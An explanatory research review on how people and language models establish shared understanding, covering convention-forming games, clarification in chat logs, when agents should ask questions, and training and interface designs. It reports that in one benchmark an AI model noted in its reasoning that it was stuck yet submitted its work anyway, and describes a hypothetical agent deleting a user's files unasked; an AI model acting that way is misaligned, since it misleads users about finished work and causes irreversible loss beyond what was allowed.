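*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) reports different results for models in a simpler game, using GPT-5 and ten tangrams. The director sent one description, the matcher chose a figure, and both then saw whether the choice was right. They couldn't discuss it, but they swapped roles after every figure and went through the set five times. People didn't know whether their partner was a person or a model.

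Human pairs improved from 81% correct to 93%, pairs of models from 56% to 99%, and mixed pairs from 54% to only about 70%. GPT-5's descriptions clearly contained enough information to identify a figure, at least for another copy of GPT-5.

In human pairs, 68% of descriptions simply compared the figure to something familiar, such as an ice skater. Pairs of models did this only 5% of the time and mostly listed shapes or mixed shapes with comparisons. Directors normally stayed closer to a description if it had worked last time, but GPT-5 didn't reliably do so when its matcher was a person.

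In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues told GPT-5 to use comparisons, to keep its descriptions very short and to shorten them further as the game went on. Its messages became as short as a person's, and 59% of its partners thought it was human, up from 12%. Accuracy improved but stayed well below that of human pairs, so length and style explain only part of the gap. They suggest that people and models interpret ambiguous shapes differently, so even a short, familiar-sounding name can mislead.

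A test with a model on both sides would have shown a result of 99%, hiding the problem. This is a reason for caution about any test where one model plays the user for another. In the basket game, pairing GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 also gave worse results than pairing it with itself, though again in very few runs.

Pairs of models got better at tangrams in one experiment but worse at baskets in the other, and members of both teams then worked together to find out why. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) ran 40 basket games, each pairing GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 with a copy of itself. In half of the games, the models were instructed to be informative but concise, while in the other half the director was explicitly instructed to keep track of its descriptions and shorten them each round.

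Accuracy was high with both prompts, so the earlier decline mostly went away. This might be because the new setup kept pictures from past rounds visible to the models, whereas the old one had shown each picture only once, or because the team had corrected its code.

Description length depended heavily on the prompt. GPT-5.5 used about 710 words a round when told to be concise, and 76% fewer when told to shorten its descriptions. By the fifth round with the second prompt, it was using names like "bunny red eye", averaging under three words per basket, and getting 97.5% of the baskets right. GPT-5.2 also shortened its descriptions, but its accuracy slipped to 92.5%, since a name like "dark round basket" may fit several baskets.

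People shorten their descriptions without being told, probably because talking and listening take effort. Models have no such pressure, and a general request for brevity didn't get them to shorten theirs. Someone who wants to settle on short names with a model may therefore have to ask for them explicitly. The two prompts also differed in other ways, such as reply format, so the instruction to shorten may not explain the whole effect. GPT-5.5, the newest model in these experiments, played only with copies of itself.

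Further training can partly teach models to shorten their references. Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025), in *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, trained models on examples of people doing this. The models' messages became up to 26% shorter, but the models still formed shared names less well than people do.

### What changes when one partner can see the other's work

In the matching games, the partners could tell whether they had understood each other only from words or from feedback afterwards. Poelitz and colleagues compared this with a situation in which one partner could see the other's board. Forty people each worked with GPT-4.1 on a series of puzzles, half of them as helpers and half as workers. The helper saw a target pattern of four pieces and gave instructions. The worker had to rebuild the pattern without seeing it, choosing from 24 pieces, many of them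 similar. In half of the sessions, the helper received a snapshot of the worker's board whenever the worker reported a move.

Pairs got more puzzles exactly right when the helper could see the board. They didn't improve over the four puzzles in either condition, even though the same pieces recurred and pairs could have reused the names they had given them. The study had only ten people in each combination of role and view, so it could have missed a small improvement.

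In earlier experiments, human pairs who couldn't see each other's work made up for it by talking more and checking more often. Pairs with GPT-4.1 used about as many words whether or not the helper could see the work. They asked for clarification and made repairs less often when the helper couldn't see it, even though mistakes were hardest to notice then.

People may have stopped trying because of exchanges like these in the logs. One person, working without a shared view, asked "is that right?" GPT-4.1 replied that it couldn't see the board and went on to the next piece instead of asking the person to describe the board. Another person told the model to rotate a piece by 90 degrees, then had to repeat the instruction when the piece came up in the next puzzle.

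People did most of the adapting. GPT-4.1 gave each piece an identification number because the program that moved the pieces required one, and people began using these numbers in instructions like "put ID0 on 0,0". This saved typing, but they had to remember the numbers or ask for a list. The model kept describing pieces at length, and people never used most of its phrases.

Poelitz and colleagues limit these findings to GPT-4.1, which is older than the models in the mixed basket and tangram games. The benefit of a shared view may outlast GPT-4.1's faults, because a person who can see a mistake doesn't need the model to report it.

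### Who asks and who repairs in ordinary chats

Most people never have to name a tangram for a chat model, and small mismatches in wording often do no harm, so logs of ordinary use give a better idea of how often misunderstandings matter. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared two collections of conversations with OpenAI models, WildChat and Bing Chat, with MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled what each turn was doing, such as clarifying, following up or correcting. Its labels matched the researchers' own fairly well on a sample of 30 conversations.

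In the chats with models, people asked for or offered clarification in 6% of their turns, and models did so in 2%. People also asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the models. The paper describes models as three times less likely than humans to clarify, but it is comparing them with the users in the same chats, who have a different role. The human assistants in MultiWOZ also clarified in only 2% of turns. Their tasks were different, so this doesn't show that 2% is enough, but it does mean the threefold gap is only weak evidence that models ask too little.

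Models differ more clearly from human assistants in how often they give overlong answers. Models gave more than the person had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, compared with 5% for human assistants. Repairs and rewordings of an earlier request together made up 23% of people's turns with models and 7% with human assistants. Among WildChat users with several conversations, 10.7% of conversations began with a repair or rewording of a request from the previous half hour.

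Misunderstandings tended to continue. In WildChat, 12% of first messages showed signs of a misunderstanding, but the chance was 30% for a message that followed one with such signs. This may be partly because some requests were difficult throughout, as with the medical follow-up questions.

Shaikh and colleagues turned the logs into a test called RIFTS, with 1,740 opening messages from WildChat. Some of these are unclear and need a question from the model, such as "I need to remove a heart". The models they tried, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, handled 96% of the clear messages properly but asked a suitable question for only about 2% of the unclear ones. A program sorted the messages by predicting how the original user would continue. It was only modestly better than chance overall, although the researchers kept just the messages it had predicted correctly and with the most confidence.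 Sorting errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap, but the models are well out of date.

### Friction in a quarter of a million conversations

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a much newer and larger study. It covers 249,834 conversations from two weeks in April and May 2026 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product. Anthropic ran the analysis with its own tool, Clio, in which a model labels every conversation and researchers see only totals for groups of similar ones. The Stanford researchers wrote the questions and interpreted the results.

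The labels deserve some caution. For each one, the researchers compared the model's answers with their own on ten WildChat conversations. The answers matched 56% of the time at first, and the researchers reworded the model's instructions until all ten matched. Because they fitted the instructions to those ten conversations, the final agreement gives little idea of the error rate on the others. They also couldn't read the Claude conversations to check the labels there.

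Friction appeared in 49.7% of the conversations studied. Friction here means anything that slows a person's progress towards a goal, including a misunderstanding, a wrong answer or a round of clarifying questions. Some of it was useful, so the figure isn't a failure rate.

The person was the source in 19.4% of the conversations with friction, nearly always by leaving something out of the request. The model was the source in 38.6%, mostly because it couldn't do what the person wanted (28.5%) or made something up (8.3%). In the remaining 42.0%, the person left something out and the model then misread the request. An incomplete request therefore played some part in about 61% of conversations with friction, counting the first and last groups but excluding a few hostile users. Better models would presumably reduce the trouble caused by limited ability. They would still lack facts the person left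 out, though they could respond with a question or flag their guess.

People actively tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of the conversations with friction, most often by correcting the model directly or supplying missing information (49.7%), or by rewording the request (22.3%). Only 0.8% started over within the same chat thread, and the analysis could not count people who opened a new one.

Some of these moves went better than others. Shao and colleagues call friction productive if it leads to clarification, refinement or learning. Questions and other attempts to resolve an ambiguity had productive outcomes in 67.1% of cases, and repairs in 61.8%. Some narrower moves did better still:

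| What the person did | Productive outcomes |
|---|---|
| Challenged the model's reasoning | 81.5% |
| Asked for a simpler output | 80.3% |
| Corrected a factual error | 76.8% |

Rewording a request without changing its substance was less successful, with clearly unproductive outcomes in 19.8% of cases.

Nobody assigned people to one move or another, so these results don't show that challenging the model more often would help. Someone who can challenge a model's reasoning probably knows the subject already, and their conversation might have gone well anyway. The measure may also be biased towards certain moves, since a clarifying question tends to produce a clarification, which counts as productive. A productive outcome isn't necessarily correct, because an exchange may also look productive when the model gives way to a mistaken objection. The advice against mere rewording is a little safer,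 because a new phrasing doesn't supply a missing fact.

Friction was often most useful in difficult work. In a third of the topics, including software debugging and brand identity design, friction was frequent and a high share of it was productive. These topics accounted for 40.8% of the tasks with serious consequences.

Such tasks were common. Shao and colleagues rated stakes by how hard a mistake would be to undo, who would see it and how much damage it could do. About a third of the conversations had no task to rate. Of the rest, 44% were consequential, such as an important email to a client, and 12% were high-stakes, such as a contract or a regulatory filing. In legal and financial guidance, about 24% were high-stakes.

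People put more effort into conversations about high-stakes tasks. These conversations averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for the most trivial tasks, and requests were about a fifth more specific. But requests generally started out vague, and 41% of people asked for the whole result at once. The longer conversations may mean that people were being careful, or that more went wrong.

The person led and the model assisted in 72% of conversations, while the model did the work with little or no human input in 18.2%. The latter was much more common for making slides (58.7%) than for personal medical guidance (4.9%). But someone who leads a conversation may not be able to judge the answers, such as a patient who asks all the questions but can't tell whether the advice is sound.

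The researchers also found that people most often reworked the output substantially, doing so in 46% of conversations about trivial tasks, 60% of those about consequential tasks and 52% of those about high-stakes ones. The share of conversations in which people used the output unchanged fell from 21% to 13% as the stakes rose, though they may have edited it after leaving the chat. They asked for explanations in 11% of conversations about consequential tasks and 21% of those about high-stakes ones.

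Shao and colleagues first suggest that this last change reflects people examining the output most closely when the stakes are highest. They later warn that human oversight may weaken in these cases, because people rework and criticise less. The figures fit both interpretations, since a person who asks Claude to explain a clause in a contract may be checking it or may simply be accepting the explanation.

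In the same study, Claude taught the person something in 67% of the conversations where the person was trying to learn or understand, which is about 47% of all conversations. Across 19 countries, how often Claude taught people had little to do with their government's score on a published index of AI readiness. But people in countries with higher scores asked for explanations more often and used answers directly less often. Because the study compared so few countries and had no information about individual users, this pattern could reflect differences in jobs, education or language as easily as skill with AI.

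These results come from one company's chat product. They exclude Claude Code and Claude Cowork, in which the model acts more independently, and they cover people who had chosen to use Claude. Because the results are totals for groups of conversations, they can't show how a particular misunderstanding began or how the person and the model resolved it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues' interviews with designers, developers and other practitioners at large technology companies show, as the logs do, that repair falls mostly on the user. The practitioners also described how teams try to reduce that work. Some teams narrow the task, specify the format of the answer or break the work into stages, so that there is less to misunderstand. Some let users undo a step or contest a result. Others ask the model to restate its assumptions or summarise where the task stands. A restatement is better evidence of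 understanding than a fitting reply, because it lets the user see a wrong guess.

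## When a model should ask, answer or act, and how it is trained to choose

When a model restates its assumptions, the person still has to spot any that are wrong. The model could instead ask before it answers or, if it can operate other software, do the job itself. These choices are about initiative, or control over what happens next in a conversation. Designers call an interface mixed-initiative when either the person or the program can take the lead.

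### Asking as a bet on what the person wants

Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) treated the choice as a decision made without knowing for certain what the user wants. Its example was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's email program Outlook. LookOut was trained on about 500 messages that called for scheduling and 500 that didn't. When the user opened a message, it estimated how likely they were to want to schedule something. It could then do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment.

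Each option has one value if the user wants an appointment and another if they don't. LookOut weights the two by their probabilities. If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, then

expected value of acting = p × (value of acting if wanted) + (1 − p) × (value of acting if unwanted)

and the same sum works for asking and for doing nothing. Suppose that filling in a wanted appointment is worth 1, and so is leaving the user alone when they want nothing, while the opposite mistakes are worth 0. Asking is worth 0.8 either way, because it gets the right result but takes some attention. Acting is then worth p, doing nothing is worth 1 − p, and asking is worth 0.8. LookOut should do nothing when p is below 20%, act when it is above 80%, and ask in between.

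The thresholds depend on the situation. An unwanted pop-up is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, so the program should require more certainty before it acts. Doing nothing does more harm when the user is in a hurry, so the program should then require less.

Horvitz also recommends that a system do less when it is unsure. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. A chat model can similarly send an outline before it writes ten pages.

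A chat model normally has to reply, so its main choice is between asking and answering. Suppose there is a 30% chance that it has misread a request, and that a misreading would lead to 20 minutes of rework for the person. Answering at once then leads to 0.3 × 20 = 6 minutes of rework on average, so a question that takes 2 minutes and removes the doubt is worth asking. If the chance of a misreading is below 10%, the average rework is less than 2 minutes (1 minute at 5%, for example), and the model should just answer.

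This assumes that the person's answer settles the matter. If it only lowers the chance of a misreading from p to q, then asking pays when

(p − q) × minutes of rework > minutes spent on the question

An answer that lowers the chance from 30% to 25% saves one minute and costs two.

Decision theorists call the left-hand side the value of information, and researchers have recently had language models estimate it. *Value of Information* (2026) proposes a method in which the model simulates the likely answers to each question it might ask and works out how much an answer would improve its decision on average. It subtracts a fixed penalty per question, then asks the best question if its remaining value is positive. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar rule but penalizes long messages more than short ones.

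Uncertainty justifies a question only if the answer could change what the model does. A model may have no idea whether Ruth is coming to York by train or by car, but it has no reason to ask if it would suggest the same hotels either way. A much smaller doubt about which Friday she means could justify a question.

Whether a model should ask also depends on whether it can get the answer another way. Groholski, Gu and Gopalan (2026), in *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue*, built a program for a simulated kitchen that speaks whenever it is unsure enough about who is doing which job. Speaking made little difference when the program could see the whole kitchen, but it sped up the work when part of it was hidden. Its partners were also programs, and there were only six runs in each condition.

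### What the sum leaves out

The time people spend answering questions is a poor measure of how annoying they find them. A person may accept two minutes of questions once, but might give up at the fifth question in a row or at one they have already answered. LookOut let users set the values themselves, which helps with differences between people but not with irritation that builds up.

The harm from an irreversible action is also hard to estimate. If there is a 1% chance that an agent will delete files that took 100 hours to make, the expected loss is one hour of work, so a two-minute question is clearly worthwhile. But to make this calculation, the model has to identify the deletion as permanent and roughly estimate the files' value, and some files, such as family photographs, can't be replaced with any amount of work.

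OpenAI (2025) uses nearly the same example in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. A user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid this, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants and ask "as appropriate", so the model must judge when to ask. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, lists a guideline from an earlier version that tells the assistant to state its assumptions as well as to ask. Stating an assumption takes less of the person's time than asking a question, since they needn't reply if the assumption is right. But it only protects them if they can still correct the result, so it helps with a draft but not with a deleted file.

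A question is also wasted if the person doesn't know the answer. In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed details from software bug reports and had GPT-5 and a smaller version of it write questions about what was missing. They counted a question as answerable if the original report contained the answer. Answerable questions tended to be about things a user could see, such as the web address in an error message, while unanswerable ones were often about the program's internal state. This is only a rough guide to what the people who wrote the reports could have answered, since they may have known more than they included. Still, someone who can't answer a question may guess, and the model may then treat the guess as a requirement.

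### When the answer comes too late

The longer an agent has worked on a wrong assumption, the less a correction can save. An agent might spend 30 actions building a table for a quarterly report before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar ones. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, express the limit as

value of an answer now ≤ value at the start × (1 − C)

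where C is the share of the work so far that depended on the missing information.

To measure how the timing of information affects success, researchers gave agents 84 tasks with a piece of information missing and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the usual number of actions. The agents couldn't ask for it. The clearest results come from a set of short tasks that use online tools. When the goal was unclear, agents that never got the missing information solved 40% of tasks in at least one of three tries, while those that had it from the start solved 80%. Agents that got it at the 10% point solved 78%, but the rate fell to 50% when it came at the 30% point and 39% at the 70% point. These tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point came after the first action or two.

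Gulati and colleagues conclude that missing inputs, such as which data to use, can wait until about halfway, but their figures give little support for waiting that long. Agents solved 33% of these tasks without the information and 46% when they received it at the 10% point, but only 36% at the 30% and 50% points, so most of the benefit was gone by the 30% point. They also write that late answers of any kind do worse than none, but this wasn't true in software repair, where learning about a missing constraint at the 90% point still raised success from 56% to 68%. Some of these results come from only a few tasks, so the exact percentages matter less than the steep early fall for goals.

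They also ran 300 sessions in which three models could ask a simulated user whenever they liked:

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | none |

When the goal was unclear, the models asked these questions too late to get most of the benefit. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may ask earlier.

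### Whether coding agents ask

Some gaps only appear once the work is under way, so a model can't ask about everything at the start. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built a test around such gaps, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. They took 300 programming and database tasks and made three to five essential facts in each missing, ambiguous or contradictory. One database task, for example, uses the phrase "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague gives the missing fact only if the question is about one of the gaps.

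The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three tries, first with all the facts supplied and then when it had to ask for them.

| Model | Databases, facts supplied | Databases, had to ask | Programming, facts supplied | Programming, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
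| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

The test is deliberately hard. An agent has to fill every gap to pass, so one that reliably filled four out of five would still fail most tasks. Trinh and colleagues also discarded tasks that agents could solve by guessing. The low scores therefore don't mean that failing to ask questions causes agents to fail nine in ten ordinary programming tasks.

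The share of gaps the agents found is more informative. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks but only 35% in the programming tasks, while GPT-5.4 asked about 23% and 27%, respectively. When Claude had to ask its database questions from the task description alone, it found only 11% of the gaps.

Finding more gaps is easy for an agent that asks about everything, so Trinh and colleagues combine two measures. Recall is the share of gaps that the agent asks about, and precision is the share of its questions that concern a gap. The combined score is their harmonic mean:

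score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions to fill four of five gaps has a recall of 80% but a precision of 8%, and scores only 14.5%. No model did well on both measures. The GPT models mostly proceeded on wrong assumptions without identifying a gap. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, but submitted its work anyway.

Newer models do much better on a test in which they are told to ask questions. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used 100 software projects based on real jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each worth at least $4,000. The agent reads an incomplete request, asks a simulated client any number of questions, and then builds the software without further contact. GPT-6 Astra delivered software that passed every check in 67% of the projects, Claude Opus 5 in 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 in 60%.

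Li and colleagues measured what the questions contributed for two of the weaker models:

| Model | No contact with the client | After asking questions | All requirements supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking questions recovered between half and two-thirds of the loss caused by the incomplete request. Most of the remaining loss probably came from information the agents never asked for. Some came from information they received but misunderstood. After the conversation, the nine models tested answered incorrectly on 3% to 6% of the requirements the client had fully explained.

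The two tests measure different skills. In *SWE-Clar*, the instructions require the agent to clarify important details and there is no penalty for asking questions, so the test measures how well agents ask rather than whether they can tell when to ask. The simulated client is also unusually helpful, because another program checks each of its replies for accuracy and completeness. Upwork staff helped write the study, and the company's records suggest that real clients are slower to state what they need. On average, only 69% of the requirements that clients added after the first request appeared in the first quarter of the conversation.

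### Rewarding what happens after the reply

Agents that can ask questions often don't, probably in large part because raters score replies one at a time. *Evaluating Multi-turn Human-AI Conversations*, a post on the evaluatingevals blog, adds that an earlier stage of training also discourages asking, because the model learns from examples in which an answer directly follows a question.

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) changed training to reward a reply for how the conversation goes after it. When Ruth asks for a hotel in York on Friday, the model first produces several possible replies, such as a list of three hotels and a question about which Friday she means. A second language model, given Ruth's real requirements, then plays her and continues the conversation from each reply several times, for a turn or two each time. A program scores each continuation as a whole, and the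 average becomes the reply's score. If the conversations that begin with the list score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, because the list was for the right Friday only once, the list gets 0.5. If those that begin with the question score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the question gets 0.8. Training then makes the model more likely to ask in similar situations.

The score for a conversation has three parts:

score = success at the task − penalty for length + rating for interactivity

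Another language model gives the rating, which rewards the assistant for engaging the user. The length penalty is meant to stop the assistant from chatting for its own sake.

In an example from Wu and colleagues, three ways of scoring the same two replies gave different results. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code that also puts everything in lower case and deletes common words, which the user didn't ask for. The other asks what the user wants. A judge that rated single replies for helpfulness preferred the code. Scoring each reply only on whether it solved the task gave both zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. Scoring the conversations that followed clearly favoured the question.

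Wu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, in this way and compared it with the original and with a version prompted to ask questions. On hard maths problems explained over several turns, the original solved 11.0%, the prompted version 12.5% and the trained version 16.5%. Averaged over maths, coding and writing, the trained version did 18.5% better than the prompted one, but this is a relative gain on low scores. Its "interactivity" rose by 46.3%, which is less impressive because the training had rewarded a similar rating.

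In another test, 201 people each wrote a short document over at least eight turns with one of the three versions of the model. People who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original, and they finished 10.4% sooner. About 57% of them gave their own document a score of 9 or 10, compared with 39%. Nobody else graded the documents, so the study doesn't show whether the trained model helped people write better.

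The version instructed to ask questions was slower than the trained one, and people often found it repetitive. One complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over". A model told to ask can easily do so at every turn, whether or not it needs more information. The trained model repeated itself less, though it also asked some people for things they had already said.

The trained model also asked for clarification when it didn't need to. On a separate set of questions, it asked about 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, but also about 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. Much of what it learned was to ask more often, which delays people whose requests are already clear.

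Other rewards are based on the quality of the questions. Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model by giving it 0.3 points for each question that addressed a gap, subtracting 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and adding points at the end for the share of gaps it had found. Its precision and recall both improved, and training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks. Vijayvargiya and colleagues rewarded a much smaller model for asking questions that were relevant to the fault and that users could answer. A coding agent using this model's questions repaired about as many faults as it did with GPT-5's, while users answered an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

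All of this training uses simulated users. Wu and colleagues found that real users wrote in shorter fragments, changed direction more unexpectedly and showed more emotion than their simulated ones. A model that learns when to ask questions from patient, well-informed simulated users may ask more than less patient or less informed people are willing or able to answer.

Asking also helps little unless the model can weigh its partner's replies. Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, argue that standard preference training doesn't teach this. In their example, players choose which of four cards, U, S, 8 and 9, to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The correct choices are U and 9. If a partner suggests the 8, a model that has only learned to go along with plausible suggestions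 will probably agree, although the 8 can't break the rule. They prove that a model with standard training will generally do worse than the best possible model when its partner's suggestions influence its actions.

### Teaching a model to anticipate the person

A model might ask fewer, better questions if it understood what the person knows and wants. Psychologists call the ability to work this out theory of mind. Researchers usually test models for it with short stories. In a classic one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the model has to say where Sally will look first.

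Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, checked whether better scores on such tests carry over to conversations. They used four existing methods of raising the scores. Two are prompts that tell the model to think ahead or to take the other person's perspective, and the other two train the model further on stories. They applied all four to Llama 3.1 8B but only three to GPT-4o, because they couldn't use one of the training methods on it. The models then worked with simulated users on school and university questions, coding and writing.

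None of the methods produced a statistically significant gain on these tasks. On the questions, GPT-4o scored 83.18 out of 100 before the changes and between 82.63 and 83.43 after. Llama scored 71.38 before, and all four methods lowered its average slightly. One of them cut its physics score by 6.6 points, a significant loss. A larger study might find a small benefit, but these averages don't suggest that it would be very useful.

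The methods did help GPT-4o with emotional support, but the gains were small and, in a study with 100 people, often too subtle for users to notice. Predicting where Sally will look may have little to do with working out what a programmer left out of a request.

Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, had more success in October by training the model to predict the user's reply to its draft. At each turn the model chooses whether to ask a question, write a draft or submit its last draft as final. When it writes a draft, it also writes the reply it expects, and if that reply sounds dissatisfied, it revises the draft up to three times before showing it to the user. Suppose Ruth mentioned her dog three messages ago and the model drafts a list of hotels. If it predicts that she will ask which ones take dogs, it can fix the list before showing it to her.

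During training, a simulated user replies to every draft, including the hidden ones, and the model learns to predict those replies more accurately. It also receives a reward for finishing the task, minus a very small penalty for the user's effort.

The table compares three versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The scores are out of 100, and each task has its own scale. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the same reward but leaves out the drafting and predicting.

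| Version | Maths | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 74.1 | 48.9 | 17.9 |
| Drafts and revises, no training in prediction | 77.8 | 47.0 | 18.0 |
| Drafts and revises, trained to predict replies | 79.6 | 51.1 | 19.1 |

The last two rows give the fairest comparison, because both versions can revise their drafts. Training in prediction helped on every task, but the gains are modest. In maths the gain is about as large as the margin of uncertainty on each score, in coding it is somewhat larger, and in writing it is about twice as large. The training also helped on all three tasks when the researchers removed the penalty for effort, so the gains are probably not all due to chance. Training in prediction also reduced the number of replies users had to write by 8% in coding and 17% in writing.

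The trained model hardly ever asked questions in maths or coding. In writing, where the request leaves most of the document unspecified, questions made up about a third of its actions. When Zeng and colleagues changed the training to keep questions frequent, scores fell on all three tasks. This fits the calculation about minutes. The maths problems were complete from the start, so the model had little to ask about. In coding, it could show a draft to learn what was missing from the request.

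A model can't replace a question with a predicted reply when only the person knows the answer. If Ruth has never mentioned a dog, rereading the conversation won't reveal whether she has one, and a model that revises its list around a guess may only become more confident in a mistake.

These results differ from those of Gong and colleagues partly because the model was trained on drafts and replies like those it would later handle, rather than on stories about other people. But the simulated user in the new study was Qwen3-32B, a larger model from the same family, and in the tangram game copies of a model understood each other far better than they understood people. Real people may be much harder to predict, and Zeng and colleagues have not yet tested the method with them.

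## Chat windows, shared workspaces and who leads

A question is easier to answer by pointing at something than by describing it, so how well a person and a model work together depends partly on the medium they use. Clark and Brennan list eight properties a medium may have and explain how losing one makes some ways of checking understanding harder. Their examples from 1991 include telephones and letters, but the list also fits three common ways of working with a chat model.

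| Property | Typed chat | Voice conversation | Document both can edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence: both share the same surroundings | No | No | Only the document |
| Visibility: each can see the other | No | No | No |
| Audibility: each can hear the other | No | Yes | No |
| Cotemporality: messages arrive about when the sender produces them | Roughly | Yes | Roughly |
| Simultaneity: both can send at once | No | Partly | Often |
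| Sequentiality: turns stay in order | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reviewability: earlier messages stay available | Yes | Only with a transcript | Yes |
| Revisability: the sender can change a message before the other gets it | Yes | No | Sometimes |

Suppose Dan wants to fit a desk into his living room without blocking the door. In a typed chat, he has to describe the whole room in words. He can correct a measurement before he sends it and scroll back to it later. But neither he nor the model can point, so he has to write "the low bookcase, not the tall one", and "left" depends on which way he is facing. If the model suggests a layout with the sofa across the doorway, Dan will notice the problem only if he pictures the layout correctly.

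Speaking takes less effort than typing, and Dan can hold a tape measure while he talks. He can interrupt as soon as the model puts the sofa in the wrong place. But he has to remember the layout as the model describes it, and he may mishear a number. People guard against this by repeating numbers aloud. In British directory enquiries calls that Clark and Brennan cite, customers did so more than 70% of the time. A voice model may also mistake a long pause for the end of Dan's turn and start to reply while he is still measuring the alcove.

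If Dan and the model can both edit a floor plan, Dan can drag the desk under the window and the model can move the sofa out of the way. Nobody has to describe the bookcase, and a blocked door is obvious. However, someone has to draw the room first, and the plan doesn't record that Dan chose the window for its daylight. The model may later move the desk, and Dan may not notice because the change doesn't arrive as a message. A chat beside the plan helps because Dan can explain his choice there and the model can report its changes.

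The benefit also depends on what each side can see. Gergle (2004), in *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology*, points out that designers of a shared visual space choose which images each partner gets, how detailed they are and how often they refresh. A model with an out-of-date picture of the plan may put the sofa where the desk now stands. An up-to-date view can help, as in the puzzle experiment where pairs did better when the helper could see the worker's board.

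### What comparisons of voice, canvases and shared search have found

Being able to revise a message seems to matter a lot. Riegel (2026), in *Say What?*, studied 919 introductory programming students who typed or spoke prompts to get a language model to produce correct code. On two of the three problems, typed prompts were more likely to work the first time than spoken prompts sent unedited. There was no difference between typed prompts and spoken prompts whose transcripts students edited before sending. But students chose how to enter their prompts, and most only typed, so those who typed or edited may have been more careful.

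*Should We Type or Talk to LLM Agents?* (2026) avoids this problem by giving models the same questions, altered to imitate either speech or typing. On arithmetic and code, models scored 6 to 7 points lower with the speech-like versions, and speech did worse in all 20 combinations of model and test. The loss was about the same on new versions of the arithmetic problems, so speech-like wording probably doesn't lower scores by stopping models from recognising questions they have seen before. Real speech may be easier or harder for models than these imitations. Still, Dan would be wise to check the transcript before he relies on a layout.

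Much of the evidence on canvases and other shared workspaces is about how people felt. In *Thinking in Graphs with CoMAP* (2026), 30 people designed project-based lessons on a visual map that they and the model could both change. They rated it higher for control and transparency than a baseline system, and used an average of 11.8 chat turns, compared with 18.6 on the baseline. The shorter chats don't necessarily mean less work, since people could do some of it on the map instead of typing.

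*DuetUI* (2025) goes further by having the person and an agent build the interface as they work. Users rated communication as much easier than with a baseline (4.11 against 3.12), but the gain in how predictable they found the AI's actions was smaller (3.08 against 2.69). Apparently, an interface can make an agent easy to correct even when its actions remain hard to predict. *Mixed-Initiative Context* (2026) lets users rearrange the material a model works from as objects on a screen. Participants' comments suggest that this suits exploratory tasks with several possible paths, but the study had no controlled comparison.

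People often work with each other as well as with a model. *Collaborative Document Editing with Multiple Users and AI Agents* (2025) points out that co-writers usually have to leave their shared document to consult a model, then remember the results and explain them to each other. It proposes putting the model inside the document.

A model can also join a conversation that people share. In *Collaborative Search Meets Large Language Models*, Gong, Liang and colleagues (2026) asked 40 pairs of students to research four topics, including air pollution and childhood autism. The partners sat in separate rooms and could communicate only through the messaging program Slack. They had up to 20 minutes per topic, and then each wrote a report alone in 10 minutes. Every pair used a different search tool for each topic.

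| Tool | Average minutes of discussion | Richness of reports (1–7) | Wording not found in other pairs' reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search, outside the chat | 16.1 | 4.56 | 61% |
| List of search results inside the chat | 17.5 | 4.48 | 59% |
| Model answering from memory | 19.3 | 4.21 | 99% |
| Model that reads the chat, searches and cites sources | 20.5 | 4.24 | 84% |
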